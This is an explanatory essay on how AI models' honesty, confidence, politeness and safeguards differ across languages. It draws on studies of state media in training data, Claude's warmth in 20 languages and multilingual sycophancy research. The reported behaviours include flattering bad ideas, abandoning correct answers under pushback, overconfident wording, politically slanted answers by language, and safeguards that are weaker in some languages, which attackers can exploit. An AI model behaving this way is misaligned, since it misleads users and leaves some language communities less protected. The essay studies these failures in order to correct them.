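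A model that knows the user is in Beijing can explain the legal risk and leave the decision to the user. If it doesn't know where the user is, it can ask, or say that the danger depends heavily on the country and give the main possibilities. Basing the warning on location also makes it easier to tell a useful warning from political discouragement, because a warning about local law should appear only when the user is in that country, whatever language they are using.

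Even when a model has the user's locale, it may answer questions about that place poorly. Jain and Chopra also tested one model, Qwen3-14B, on factual questions about the cultures of 29 regions, and its accuracy on the same country changed with the prompt language. A user who says she is in Kenya may still get better information in one of her languages than in another. This is a fault to fix, since the facts about Kenya are the same in both.

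Norms about family, work and religion are harder, because neither language nor locale settles what a particular person believes. In the invented example, knowing the country raised the share of users who would agree with the model from 54% to 70%, and better data about countries would not raise it further. The most useful information is what users say about themselves, especially when they describe their situation rather than give a label. If a user says only "I'm Indian", the model may fall back on a stereotype. It can learn what the user wants and who will be affected from "My parents expect me to live with them until I marry, and I'd like to, but my job is in another city".

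Many people won't write that much, and a model that questions everyone about their background would be tiresome and sometimes intrusive. It can keep its questions for cases like Sari's, and otherwise give an answer that works in most families and state the assumption behind it, so that the user can correct it. For example, it can add "if your parents would take this badly" instead of guessing from the user's language whether they would.

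Relying on what users say carries its own risk of *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is accurate or useful. Piper, who says she is not a cultural relativist, objects to training a sexist AI to cater to people with sexist views. She also values people everywhere getting largely the same answers, because this keeps them in "a single shared reality". Her objection applies equally to a model that adapts to a user's stated beliefs and to one that adapts to a language.

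What users say about their situation can change the model's advice, but it should not change the commitments in the fixed core. Suppose a father writes that he can pay for only one child's degree, and that everyone in his community would choose his son over his more studious daughter. The model should take the community's reaction seriously, since he and his daughter will have to live with it. It can suggest looking for relatives who might support her, or for a scholarship that would let both children study. It should also tell him that his daughter's education matters as much as his son's, whichever language he writes in and whatever his neighbours think.

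## Honesty and factual substance

Almost every society condemns deception, but people disagree about whether it is wrong to deny something out of modesty or lie to comfort someone, and about whether doctors should always tell dying patients the truth. These disagreements make honesty harder to put in the fixed core than it may seem.

### Four parts of honesty

Suppose Mrs Choi, a 72-year-old in Los Angeles who speaks Korean and some English, uploads a hospital report and asks a model to explain it. According to the report, she has colon cancer that has spread to her liver, and chemotherapy may slow it but probably won't cure it. The model could mislead her in four ways:

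- It could assert a falsehood, such as that the tumour is benign.
- It could express the wrong degree of confidence, for instance by promising that chemotherapy will work.
- It could omit something that matters, by explaining the tumour in her colon and leaving out her liver.
- It could mislead by emphasis, by mentioning her liver in half a sentence after six paragraphs about diet.

An auditor can check Korean and English replies for false assertions, misplaced confidence, omissions and misleading emphasis. To find false assertions, the auditor compares the claims in each reply with the medical report. To check confidence, the auditor compares how sure the model sounds with how often it is right. To find omissions, the auditor checks each reply against a list, drawn up in advance, of the facts a patient would need. A reply can include every fact on the list and still mislead through emphasis,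 so the auditor also has to show the replies to readers of each language and ask what they concluded. If 90% of the English reply's readers understand that the illness is probably incurable, but only 55% of the Korean reply's readers do, the Korean reply is probably misleading, even if every sentence in it is true.

All four parts belong in the fixed core. If the core prohibited only false assertions, a model could comply in Korean and still use true sentences to leave Mrs Choi believing that she will recover. She would be no better off than if the model had lied to her.

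Only the ban on false assertions applies directly to the model's words. The other three parts concern what a reader ends up believing, so the wording that satisfies them can differ between languages. A Korean reply might lead up to the bad news more slowly than an English one, as long as Mrs Choi understands it equally well. Relevant facts, such as insurance rules, can also differ by locale. The part about omission is the most flexible of the four because a user can choose not to hear something.

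### Modest lies and kind lies

Some of the best-known evidence that cultures judge lies differently comes from studies of children. In *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, Kang Lee and colleagues (1997) presented four short stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11 from both countries. A child deliberately does something good in two of the stories and something bad in the other two. A teacher then asks who did it, and the child either lies or tells the truth.

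Chinese children rated lying about a good deed more favourably than Canadian children did, and telling the truth about it less favourably. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the value Chinese culture places on modesty. When the deed was bad, children in both countries approved of telling the truth and disapproved of lying. Most children in both cultures recognise the modest lie as a lie, but they differ on whether it is good.

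More recent work suggests that modesty weakens the preference for honesty in China without reversing it overall. In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, Ma, Chen and Yik (2026) asked Chinese children and college students to compare two people with the same test result, one who reported it accurately and one who falsely played it down. The odds that participants would pick the truth-teller as the warmer person were about 1.8 to 1, compared with almost 15 to 1 when the liar had boasted instead. Participants who recognised playing down the result as modest favoured the truth-teller much less, and the college students were evenly split over which person deserved more praise.

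Ma and colleagues also asked participants which of the two people they would rather learn the names of unfamiliar objects from. Participants still tended to choose the truth-teller over the modest liar, with odds of about 2.6 to 1. This result is the most relevant to AI systems, because people mostly consult them for information.

A model also has few good deeds to be modest about, so the closest equivalent is modesty about its own work. This can harm the user, whereas a modest denial between classmates rarely harms the listener. For example, if a model translates a contract well but tells a Chinese user that the translation is probably poor, the user may pay a translator unnecessarily.

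Kind lies are a harder case, because approval of them isn't limited to cultures that prize modesty. Across three experiments, *Are liars ethical?* (2014) found that participants judged people who lied to benefit others as more moral than people who told the truth. These judgements depended on how the lie affected the person deceived, not how it affected the liar. This doesn't justify a model lying about a failing business plan or a serious illness, because users who rely on such a lie may lose money or miss treatment. A lie about whether a finished wedding speech was good does less harm. But someone who asks a model for its assessment usually has friends who can tell kind lies, and if the model tells them too, users who need to know whether their work is good can't rely on its praise.

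### When a false sentence deceives nobody

In Japan, someone giving a present may call it a trifling thing, even if it was expensive. The recipient doesn't conclude that it is cheap, because the phrase is a polite formula. A model that uses such a formula in a letter is therefore not lying.

What makes it harmless is that people use it whether or not it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. For a remark of praise about a plan, it gives

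odds that the plan is good, after the praise = odds before × P(praise | good plan) / P(praise | bad plan)

If advisers in one community praise 95% of good plans and 95% of bad ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and their praise is a formality that should not change anyone's opinion. If advisers in another community praise 95% of good plans but only 30% of bad ones, the ratio is about 3.2, so their praise is informative. A listener there who thought a plan equally likely to be good or bad should, after hearing the same praise, think it 76% likely to be good.

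The relevant probabilities are those the listener has learned from other people. A developer can't turn a misleading compliment into a polite formula by having the model give it to everyone, because each user sees only their own conversation. The model also can't be sure which convention a user knows. A Korean speaker who grew up in Los Angeles may take literally a compliment her grandmother would dismiss as politeness. The model can still use the formula if the rest of the reply makes the truth plain, as in "This is a thoughtful plan, but it loses money on every lunch."

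A formula also has to be about something the listener doesn't need to learn from it. "You'll be well again soon" is a conventional wish on a get-well card, but it is a false prognosis when given as the answer to Mrs Choi's question about her report.

### Telling patients and telling families

Medicine offers stronger evidence for variation, because the disagreement is among adults, the facts are grave and those who favour withholding them have serious reasons. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They described a patient whose cancer had spread and couldn't be cured.

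| Share who agreed | European American | African American | Mexican American | Korean American |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor should tell the patient about the cancer | 87% | 88% | 65% | 47% |
| The doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 69% | 63% | 48% | 35% |
| The patient should make the decision about life support | 65% | 60% | 41% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family. Many Korean and Mexican Americans thought that only the family should know and relatives should carry the burden of the decisions. Blackhall and colleagues cite an Italian oncologist who describes a similar view, that autonomy isolates patients who are too ill to make meaningful choices. *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life*, a guide for family doctors, reports that people in some cultures regard disclosing a serious illness as disrespectful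 or even harmful.

A model that treated the use of Korean as a sign that it should conceal a diagnosis would go against the views of almost half the Korean Americans in this survey, all of whom chose to be interviewed in Korean. Among those aged 81 or older, 25% thought the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 52% of younger participants. Among Mexican Americans, the figure was 83% for those who used more English and mixed more with English speakers, and 60% for the rest. The interviews are three decades old, and the interviewers asked what doctors should tell *a patient*, so the answers don't establish what the participants wanted for themselves.

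Norms can also change quickly within one language. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, in 1847, called on doctors to protect patients from bad news, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures*. In a 1961 survey that Blackhall and colleagues cite, 90% of American doctors did not tell patients they had cancer, but by 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them.

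Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to know about their illness and take part in decisions, or would rather leave this to their family. They argue that letting a patient choose the family-centred approach respects her autonomy.

A model can follow the same advice. If Mrs Choi writes, in either language, "Just tell me what to do next, my son is dealing with the rest," the model can explain her appointments and medicines and leave out the prognosis. This is still honest because she knows she hasn't heard everything and can ask for the rest at any time. If she later asks whether the cancer can be cured, the model should tell her what the report indicates, as gently as it can.

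It's different if her son asks the model to translate the report for her and replace "cancer" with "inflammation". She would believe something false without having agreed to it. Leaving out the sentence about her liver without telling her would also deceive her, because she would think the translation was complete. The model should refuse to write either version, whichever language he writes in. It can still help him find out how much his mother wants to know, or suggest how he might raise the subject. It can also write her a note about her medicines that isn't presented as the report.

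He might answer that he knows his mother and that she would want to be spared. He may be right, and if she has asked him to handle such news, he is carrying out her wish. But the model has no evidence beyond what he says. Asking her would do much less harm than guessing wrongly, which could lead her to accept or refuse chemotherapy without knowing what it is for.

Some families object that asking "How much would you like to know?" gives away bad news, since nobody asks it about good news. The model can avoid this by offering every user who uploads a medical report a choice between the full findings and only the next steps, whatever the report contains.

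### Confidence in different languages

Words such as "perhaps", "probably" and "certainly" affect how sure a statement sounds, and languages differ in how often people use such words and how seriously they take them. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested models in five languages and found that they were overconfident in every one, often sounding certain when they were wrong. The degree of overconfidence varied, and the models hedged more in Japanese than in English.

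The study also measured how often bilingual people relied on the models' answers, and found high reliance in every language, including Japanese, where the models hedged more. Differences in reliance between languages cancelled out the differences in how confident the models sounded.

Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 20% of a model's English answers contain a hedge, and readers rely on 40% of the hedged answers and 90% of the others. Overall, they rely on 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90% = 80% of answers. In Japanese, 40% of the answers contain a hedge, but readers treat many hedges as good manners and rely on 65% of the hedged answers. If they also rely on 90% of the others, they rely on 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 90% = 80% of answers overall. The Japanese answers look twice as cautious, but readers are just as likely to act on a wrong answer.

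An auditor who counted hedges would reach the wrong conclusion about both languages. Requiring equal numbers of hedges could make matters worse, since a Japanese reply with only as many hedges as an English one might sound more certain than the model had reason to be. The reader's level of trust should match the reliability of the answer.

A model should express the same confidence across languages only when its answers are equally reliable. If it is right about drug interactions 95% of the time in English and 75% in Swahili, sounding equally sure in both would mislead the Swahili speaker. It would be better to improve the Swahili answers, but until that happens, the model should make its greater uncertainty clear.

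Models seem to be worse at judging their own reliability in the languages where they make more mistakes. A model is *well calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that calibration was generally poorer outside English, especially in languages that have little training data or are least like English. Adding examples in several languages when adjusting a model's confidence reduced the calibration errors but did not eliminate them. These findings date from 2022 and 2024, so the size of the gap in today's best models may be quite different.

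### State media in the training data

Unlike Mrs Choi, who can decide how much she hears about her illness, people who ask a model about a government can't control whose writing shaped the answer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of whether governments that control the press also influence AI models through their training text.

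Researchers compared about 190 million Chinese web documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million of the web documents (1.64%) shared long stretches of text with an article in one of the two collections, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text.

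Companies rarely reveal what they train on, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of Chinese state media in commercial models. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media, gave five models the first ten words and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. That rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so the models had probably seen state media in training.

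To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate versions on government-scripted news, on other state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and on ordinary Chinese web text. They saved each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and compared its answers to 144 questions about China with the original model's. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese.

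The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less, which helps to separate the effect of government scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles denied it and called China a democratic country. The experiment may exaggerate what happens in commercial training, because the scripted articles came last and text used late in training tends to have more influence.

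The researchers then put 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system to GPT-3.5 in both Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model did the judging, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party produced the same pattern.

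The last study covered 37 countries, from Turkmenistan to Norway, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The less free a country's press, the more often models gave a more favourable answer about its government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. It did not appear when they used the same local languages to ask about the United States or China, so a general tendency to answer more favourably in some languages doesn't explain it.

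The models in the paper are old, but the result has held up in newer ones. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, repeated the main studies in 2026 and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. Every newer model he tested still gave answers more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. The paper counts independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with propaganda outlets, so the share alone doesn't show how slanted a language's data is.

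None of this measures accuracy. The research assistants judged which answer was more favourable, and the 75.3% doesn't show how large the differences were. English-language writing about China has its own slants, but a model that tells one reader that China is an autocracy and another that it is a democracy has misinformed at least one of them, unless "democracy" means something different in each answer. In the scripted version it did, because the model used the Party's idea of "people's democracy". An honest answer in either language would explain that the government uses the word in this sense, and that voters can't remove the Party from power.

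Popular belief doesn't settle how a government works, so the Chinese answers can't be defended as cultural adaptation just because they may reflect what Chinese speakers think. A censored press is also poor evidence of what people believe. And a student in Taipei who asks about the Party in Chinese may get a more favourable answer than her classmate who asks in English, although neither asked for a favourable one.

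Unlike Mrs Choi, who knows what she has declined to hear, the student doesn't know that anything has changed, so she can't object to it or correct for it. The developer may not have chosen the difference either. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, Waight and colleagues report no evidence that governments had been trying to influence the models, though they expect governments to try in future. This distinguishes the effect from the restrictions Chinese law imposes on Chinese developers, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines.

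Removing all government text from the training data would also remove information users need, such as tax rules and vaccination schedules. Developers would do better to identify copied scripts wherever they appear and train models to attribute a government's claims to the government. Waight and colleagues warn against an easier fix, in which a company removes the difference between languages by silently translating every question. The student in Taipei would then get the same answer in both languages, so she could no longer discover a slant by comparing them.

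## Politeness, warmth and frank criticism

If a model is gentler in one language than in another, two people can read about the same facts and come away with different beliefs. The lunch-delivery business that loses money on every sale is a simple example. Nobody disputes the arithmetic, and the only difficulty is telling someone that a plan they care about will fail. Linguists have long studied how people deliver this kind of news, and they disagree about how much of it is the same everywhere.

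### Face and the weight of a criticism

The best-known theory of politeness is built on *face*, the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. Brown and Levinson (1987), in *Politeness*, divided it into positive face, the desire for approval, and negative face, the desire for freedom from interference. "Your plan will fail" threatens the listener's positive face, and "don't quit your job" threatens their negative face.

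The more a remark threatens face, the more trouble people take to soften it. Brown and Levinson express the weight of the threat as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition their culture considers that kind of remark. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5. When an analyst tells a close friend that her calculations are wrong, the weight might be 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. When he says the same to a company director he hardly knows, it might be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In a culture that considers corrections a more serious imposition, with R at 5, the same two remarks would weigh 7 and 14.

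As the weight rises, people move from plain statements towards hints, and eventually say nothing. An adviser could raise the problem with the lunch business in several ways:

- Plainly: "You lose money on every lunch."
- With positive politeness, which shows approval: "The menu is great, so let's fix the price, which is below your costs."
- With negative politeness, which avoids imposing: "I may have misread this, but the price seems to be below your costs."
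- With a hint: "Delivery costs catch out a lot of new businesses."

The owner learns from both the plain statement and the compliment that his price is below cost. The apology makes this fact sound doubtful, though it is certain, and the hint requires him to guess that the remark is about his own plan. Politeness can therefore change the content of advice as well as its delivery.

It is unclear what values social distance (D) and relative power (P) should have for an AI system. People don't know a chatbot personally, yet they tell it things they hide from their friends. The user can't fire it but can switch to a competitor. A model may imitate whichever relationships are common in its training text for a language, such as younger people addressing their elders.

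The theory also helps explain sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's face. A model that protects positive face too much gives undeserved praise, and one that protects negative face too much avoids correcting a user who is plainly wrong.

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) found signs of this in English. They had models choose feedback on a performance from eight options, such as "was bad" and "wasn't terrible", and compared the choices with people's. When the aim was to be kind and informative about a very poor performance, people and the larger models tended to choose "wasn't terrible". When the aim was only to inform, people often switched to "was bad", but the models sometimes still softened their criticism. The models dated from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

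### Grammar that forces a choice

The linguists Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide objected that Brown and Levinson treat politeness as a strategy that speakers choose to protect face. They argued that much of Japanese politeness is compulsory. Pizziconi's *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language* sets out their case and disputes part of it.

Matsumoto gives the example of "Today is Saturday", a sentence that threatens nobody. A Japanese speaker still has to choose between the casual *kyoo wa doyoobi da*, the polite *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* and the very formal *kyoo wa doyoobi de gozaimasu*. All three state the same fact, and the choice depends on who is speaking to whom. Ide calls this *wakimae*, or discernment, which means recognising one's place in a situation and using the form that fits it. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide traces it partly to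 the Japanese distinction between one's own group (*uchi*) and outsiders (*soto*).

Matsumoto also argued that negative face is alien to Japanese culture. People who have just met say *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, which literally asks the listener to treat the speaker favourably. This is good manners in Japan, although it counts as an imposition under Brown and Levinson's theory.

Pizziconi thinks this goes too far, because Japanese speakers also soften remarks that do threaten face. For example, someone who thinks a friend is getting carried away may phrase the remark as a question. On this view, cultures differ more in what counts as losing face, and in how much open attention face needs, than in how people protect it. But Pizziconi agrees that Brown and Levinson paid too little attention to fixed norms and to R, the part of their formula that varies with culture.

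Whoever is right about face, the Japanese examples show that a model can't have the same manner in every language. To write "Today is Saturday" in Japanese, it has to choose a form that indicates its relationship to the user. English has no matching choice, so a model couldn't meet a developer's requirement to use the same level of formality in both languages.

This is no reason for a model to be vague, however. *Desu* is more polite than *da*, but "today is Saturday" is equally certain with either. A Japanese adviser can use the most formal grammar to say that a business loses money on every lunch it sells. Hedges, hints and praise are different, because the speaker chooses them and they can affect what the listener believes.

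### Claude's warmth in 20 languages

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of differences of this kind in real conversations with Claude. The sample was 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. It was split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

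The researchers grouped 3,307 values from their earlier work into 339 broader ones. Claude then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in each conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so that the researchers could control for them. Without those controls, Claude might have looked warmer in Hindi only because Hindi speakers asked about more personal matters.

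Finally, a statistical technique found which values tended to appear together and summarised them as four axes.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Leaned to the first end | Leaned to the second end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference vs. Caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
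| Depth vs. Brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results, optimisation | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour, and more often affirmed people's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

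The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This does not mean that language accounts for 15% of Claude's behaviour. The axes leave out most of the variation between conversations, so two languages with identical scores could still differ in other ways.

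Average differences can also be small compared with the differences between individual conversations, as Anthropic notes about its models. On the deference and caution axis, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference. If both models' conversations follow a bell curve with about the same spread, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time. Claude can likewise be warmer in Hindi than in Russian on average and still be tougher in many Hindi conversations than in many Russian ones.

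A warmer score doesn't necessarily mean less criticism. If a Hindi reply contained every criticism in the Russian one and added some encouragement, it would score as warmer. The description of Claude affirming people's ideas in Hindi is more worrying, since praise for a bad idea is misleading. But the prompts were not parallel across languages, and the controls did not cover how good the users' ideas were. If Russian speakers sent weaker drafts, Claude would have been right to criticise them more.

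The labels may also be biased. Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned them and may have labelled ordinary Hindi courtesies as special warmth. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but, according to The Decoder, could not rule out remaining bias.

Anthropic says it isn't sure "how much of this variation is desirable". Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or it may match the company's intentions better in some languages than in others and so serve some communities worse. Anthropic wants to learn which kinds of variation speakers of each language would like. Those preferences matter but aren't enough to decide the question, since someone may prefer an encouraging reply only because they don't know what it left out.

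### Sycophancy in different languages

Claude may be adapting well if it praises people more in Hindi because Hindi speakers do, but *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned it while asking for search terms or papers, so the model could respond with or without correcting it. The researchers labelled the phrases in each reply that praised, confirmed, refuted or indirectly questioned the statement.

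Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, although sociolinguists report that compliments are common in American English and more restrained in South and East Asia. The way the models disagreed fit local norms better. When they pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they mostly did so only indirectly, which matches the usual description of speakers of these languages as communicating more implicitly.

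Several other studies have compared sycophancy across languages, and their results differ on which language is worst. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) tested three older models on 353 opinions about subjects such as abortion and climate change. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 73 of them in Arabic and 11 in English. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 in Arabic and 63 in English, and never disagreed in Arabic. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed most often in French. But the prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user, and agreeing with a friend's opinion isn't always flattery, because a model might favour that side of the question in Arabic.

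In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six small or mid-sized open models in 38 languages. They wrote two replies to each prompt, one that went along with the user and one that didn't, and checked which one the model gave a higher probability. Mistral 7B favoured the sycophantic reply 28% of the time in languages with plenty of training data and 53% of the time in a group with less, which included Hindi. Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages, scored about 20% in both groups, so the difference isn't inevitable. But Sarvam-M's rate rose to 57% in a third group of languages that are almost absent from training, such as Khmer and Lao.

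A model that understood a language too poorly to tell the two replies apart would favour the sycophantic one about half the time, so rates near 50% could reflect poor comprehension and are hard to interpret. Poor comprehension can't explain all the results, because several models passed 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, dealt with this problem by first checking whether a model knew the answer. They asked three models factual questions in six languages, then challenged the answers with remarks such as "Most people disagree with that answer." They counted a model as sycophantic only when it abandoned a correct answer, since a model that was wrong from the start might not have known the answer. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned 64% of its correct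 answers in English and only 10% in Japanese, although it knew more of the answers in English. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned between 16% and 26% in every language.

The language in which a model is most sycophantic varies between models. Models are often more sycophantic in languages with little training data, and one likely cause is that training against sycophancy only partly carries over from one language to another. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small Qwen model against sycophancy using only English examples, and its sycophancy rate in Chinese fell from 98% to 75%.

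Most of these studies used questions about facts or opinions with short right or wrong answers. Feedback on a business plan is harder to score, because a reply can contain the correct criticism and still leave the user thinking the plan is good.

### The same-belief test

As with Mrs Choi's hospital report, softening should be judged by its effect on readers. Whichever language a reply is in, a competent speaker of that language should come away with the same true belief about the facts and the same grounds for action.

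The lunch business loses money on each lunch, so selling more lunches increases the loss. These facts give the owner a strong reason to keep his job unless he can raise the price or cut the costs. A reader could learn the facts and still miss that reason, for example by assuming that every new business loses money at first and that growth will fix it.

How confident a reply sounds to readers and whether they act on it need separate checks, because one may not predict the other. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident a model sounded in short answers. Japanese speakers rated the most confident wording lower than speakers of the other languages did, and Hindi and Italian speakers rated the least confident wording relatively high. Each language had at most ten raters, and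 a model wrote the answers separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, bilingual people relied on confidently worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. If both results hold, Japanese readers can find a reply less confident and still be more likely to act on it.

*Pushback in a Haystack* comes close to running the same-belief test. In the study, 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Depending on the person, the reply refuted the statement outright, questioned it indirectly, praised or confirmed it before questioning it indirectly, or only affirmed it.

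In English and German, only outright refutation reliably moved people towards the truth. Even then, people rated the false statement inaccurate less than half the time (47% in English and 44% in German). After indirect pushback, the figure was 29% in both languages. One reason may be that the replies to such requests averaged 47 lines, and only two or three lines contained the correction.

Chinese speakers, by contrast, significantly changed their beliefs only after replies that affirmed the statement first and then questioned it indirectly. This may be a real difference in how people take criticism, or it may reflect the sample, since the Chinese participants were better educated than the others and beliefs changed by very different amounts from person to person. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the bluntest reply is the most informative everywhere. A blunt reply that makes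 readers in one language dismiss the adviser fails the same-belief test, just as a flattering one does.

The researchers left Hindi and Yoruba out of this part of the study because the models' replies in those languages didn't consistently sound natural. The results therefore don't show whether Hindi readers see through the models' praise and indirectness.

Speakers of the same language don't all share the same politeness conventions, so the safest approach is for the model to state the decisive fact plainly at least once, however gentle the rest of the reply is.

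The test doesn't cover everything that matters about warmth. Suppose a widow asks how to close her husband's bank account. In Hindi the model offers condolences before listing the documents she needs, and in Russian it gives only the list. Both replies leave her with the same beliefs and the same grounds for action. But if Russian speakers would also expect some sympathy, the Russian reply serves her worse, and the model's greater reserve in Russian doesn't reflect their norms.

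### One business plan in three languages

Suppose the user expects to sell 50 lunches a day at 10 dollars each, and each costs 12 dollars to cook and deliver. He would lose 100 dollars a day. He asks in English, Japanese or Hindi for an honest opinion, with the amounts in his own currency.

An acceptable English reply might begin with a sentence about his careful research into local offices. It might then say that he shouldn't quit his job for this plan as it stands, because he would lose 2 dollars on each lunch and more customers would increase the loss. It might end by asking whether people would pay 13 dollars and suggest a small weekend trial to find out.

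A sycophantic English reply calls the plan "a strong concept with real potential" and gives five tips for launching it. The fourth, "watch your margins as you scale", is sound advice for many businesses, but it implies that his plan has a profit margin. He would probably conclude that he should launch now and deal with costs later.

In Japanese, an acceptable reply uses the polite *desu* and *masu* forms, thanks him for sharing the plan and mentions the care he has taken over ingredients. It sets out the calculation before giving a verdict, so that he sees the daily loss for himself. It then says that continuing the business at this price would be difficult, and that it would be safer to stay in his job until the price or the costs change. "Difficult" is often a polite way of saying no in Japanese, but he doesn't need to know that here because he has already seen the figures.

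The sycophantic Japanese reply needn't contain any flattery. It could say in flawless formal language that there may be some room for further consideration regarding costs, and wish him success. A user who hasn't noticed that his price is below his costs is unlikely to work it out from this. Still, any competent Japanese reader might recognise the remark as a serious warning. This can be tested by showing the reply to Japanese readers and asking them what will happen if he sells 50 lunches a day. The reply passes if about as many of them answer correctly as readers of the acceptable English reply, and they are just as likely to advise him to keep his job.

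An acceptable Hindi reply can be much warmer than the English one. In it, the AI system addresses the user as *aap*, the respectful "you", and spends a few sentences on his courage and his wish to build something for his family. It then gives that concern as its reason for being frank. Because these are his family's savings, he needs to know that he loses money on every lunch and that selling more lunches would use up the savings faster. The system advises him not to resign yet and offers to help him set a price that covers his costs.

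The sycophantic Hindi reply opens with the same kind words and continues in that tone. It tells him that hard work will surely bring success and recommends spending more on marketing, which would bring in more customers and increase his losses. Near the end, it mentions that the price needs a minor adjustment. *Pushback in a Haystack* gives a Hindi phrase meaning "I would like to correct one small thing" as an example of indirect pushback. The phrase would be a considerate way to point out a spelling mistake on the menu, but it seriously understates a flaw that will cost him his savings.

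These openings are only defaults. If he writes in Hindi that he has heard enough encouragement from his relatives and wants only the problems, the model should leave out the compliments and start with the loss on each lunch.

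## Harm avoidance, human rights and contested moral questions

How much a model's response should vary by language depends on the request. If someone asks for help making a bomb, the model should refuse in every language. If someone writes that she wants to die, the model should try to keep her safe in every language, but the right helpline depends on where she lives. If someone asks whether abortion is wrong, informed people disagree, so it is unclear whether the model should give a verdict at all. A developer who applied one rule to all three would either impose a single view of abortion on users everywhere or let help with bomb-making vary by culture.

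### Severe harm

An AI system's safeguards against helping with bomb-making or child abuse should be equally strong in every language. Nobody seriously defends weaker safeguards in some languages as cultural adaptation. An attacker can choose the language where they are weakest, and the victims have no say in that choice. The open questions are how large the gaps between languages are and how well tests measure them.

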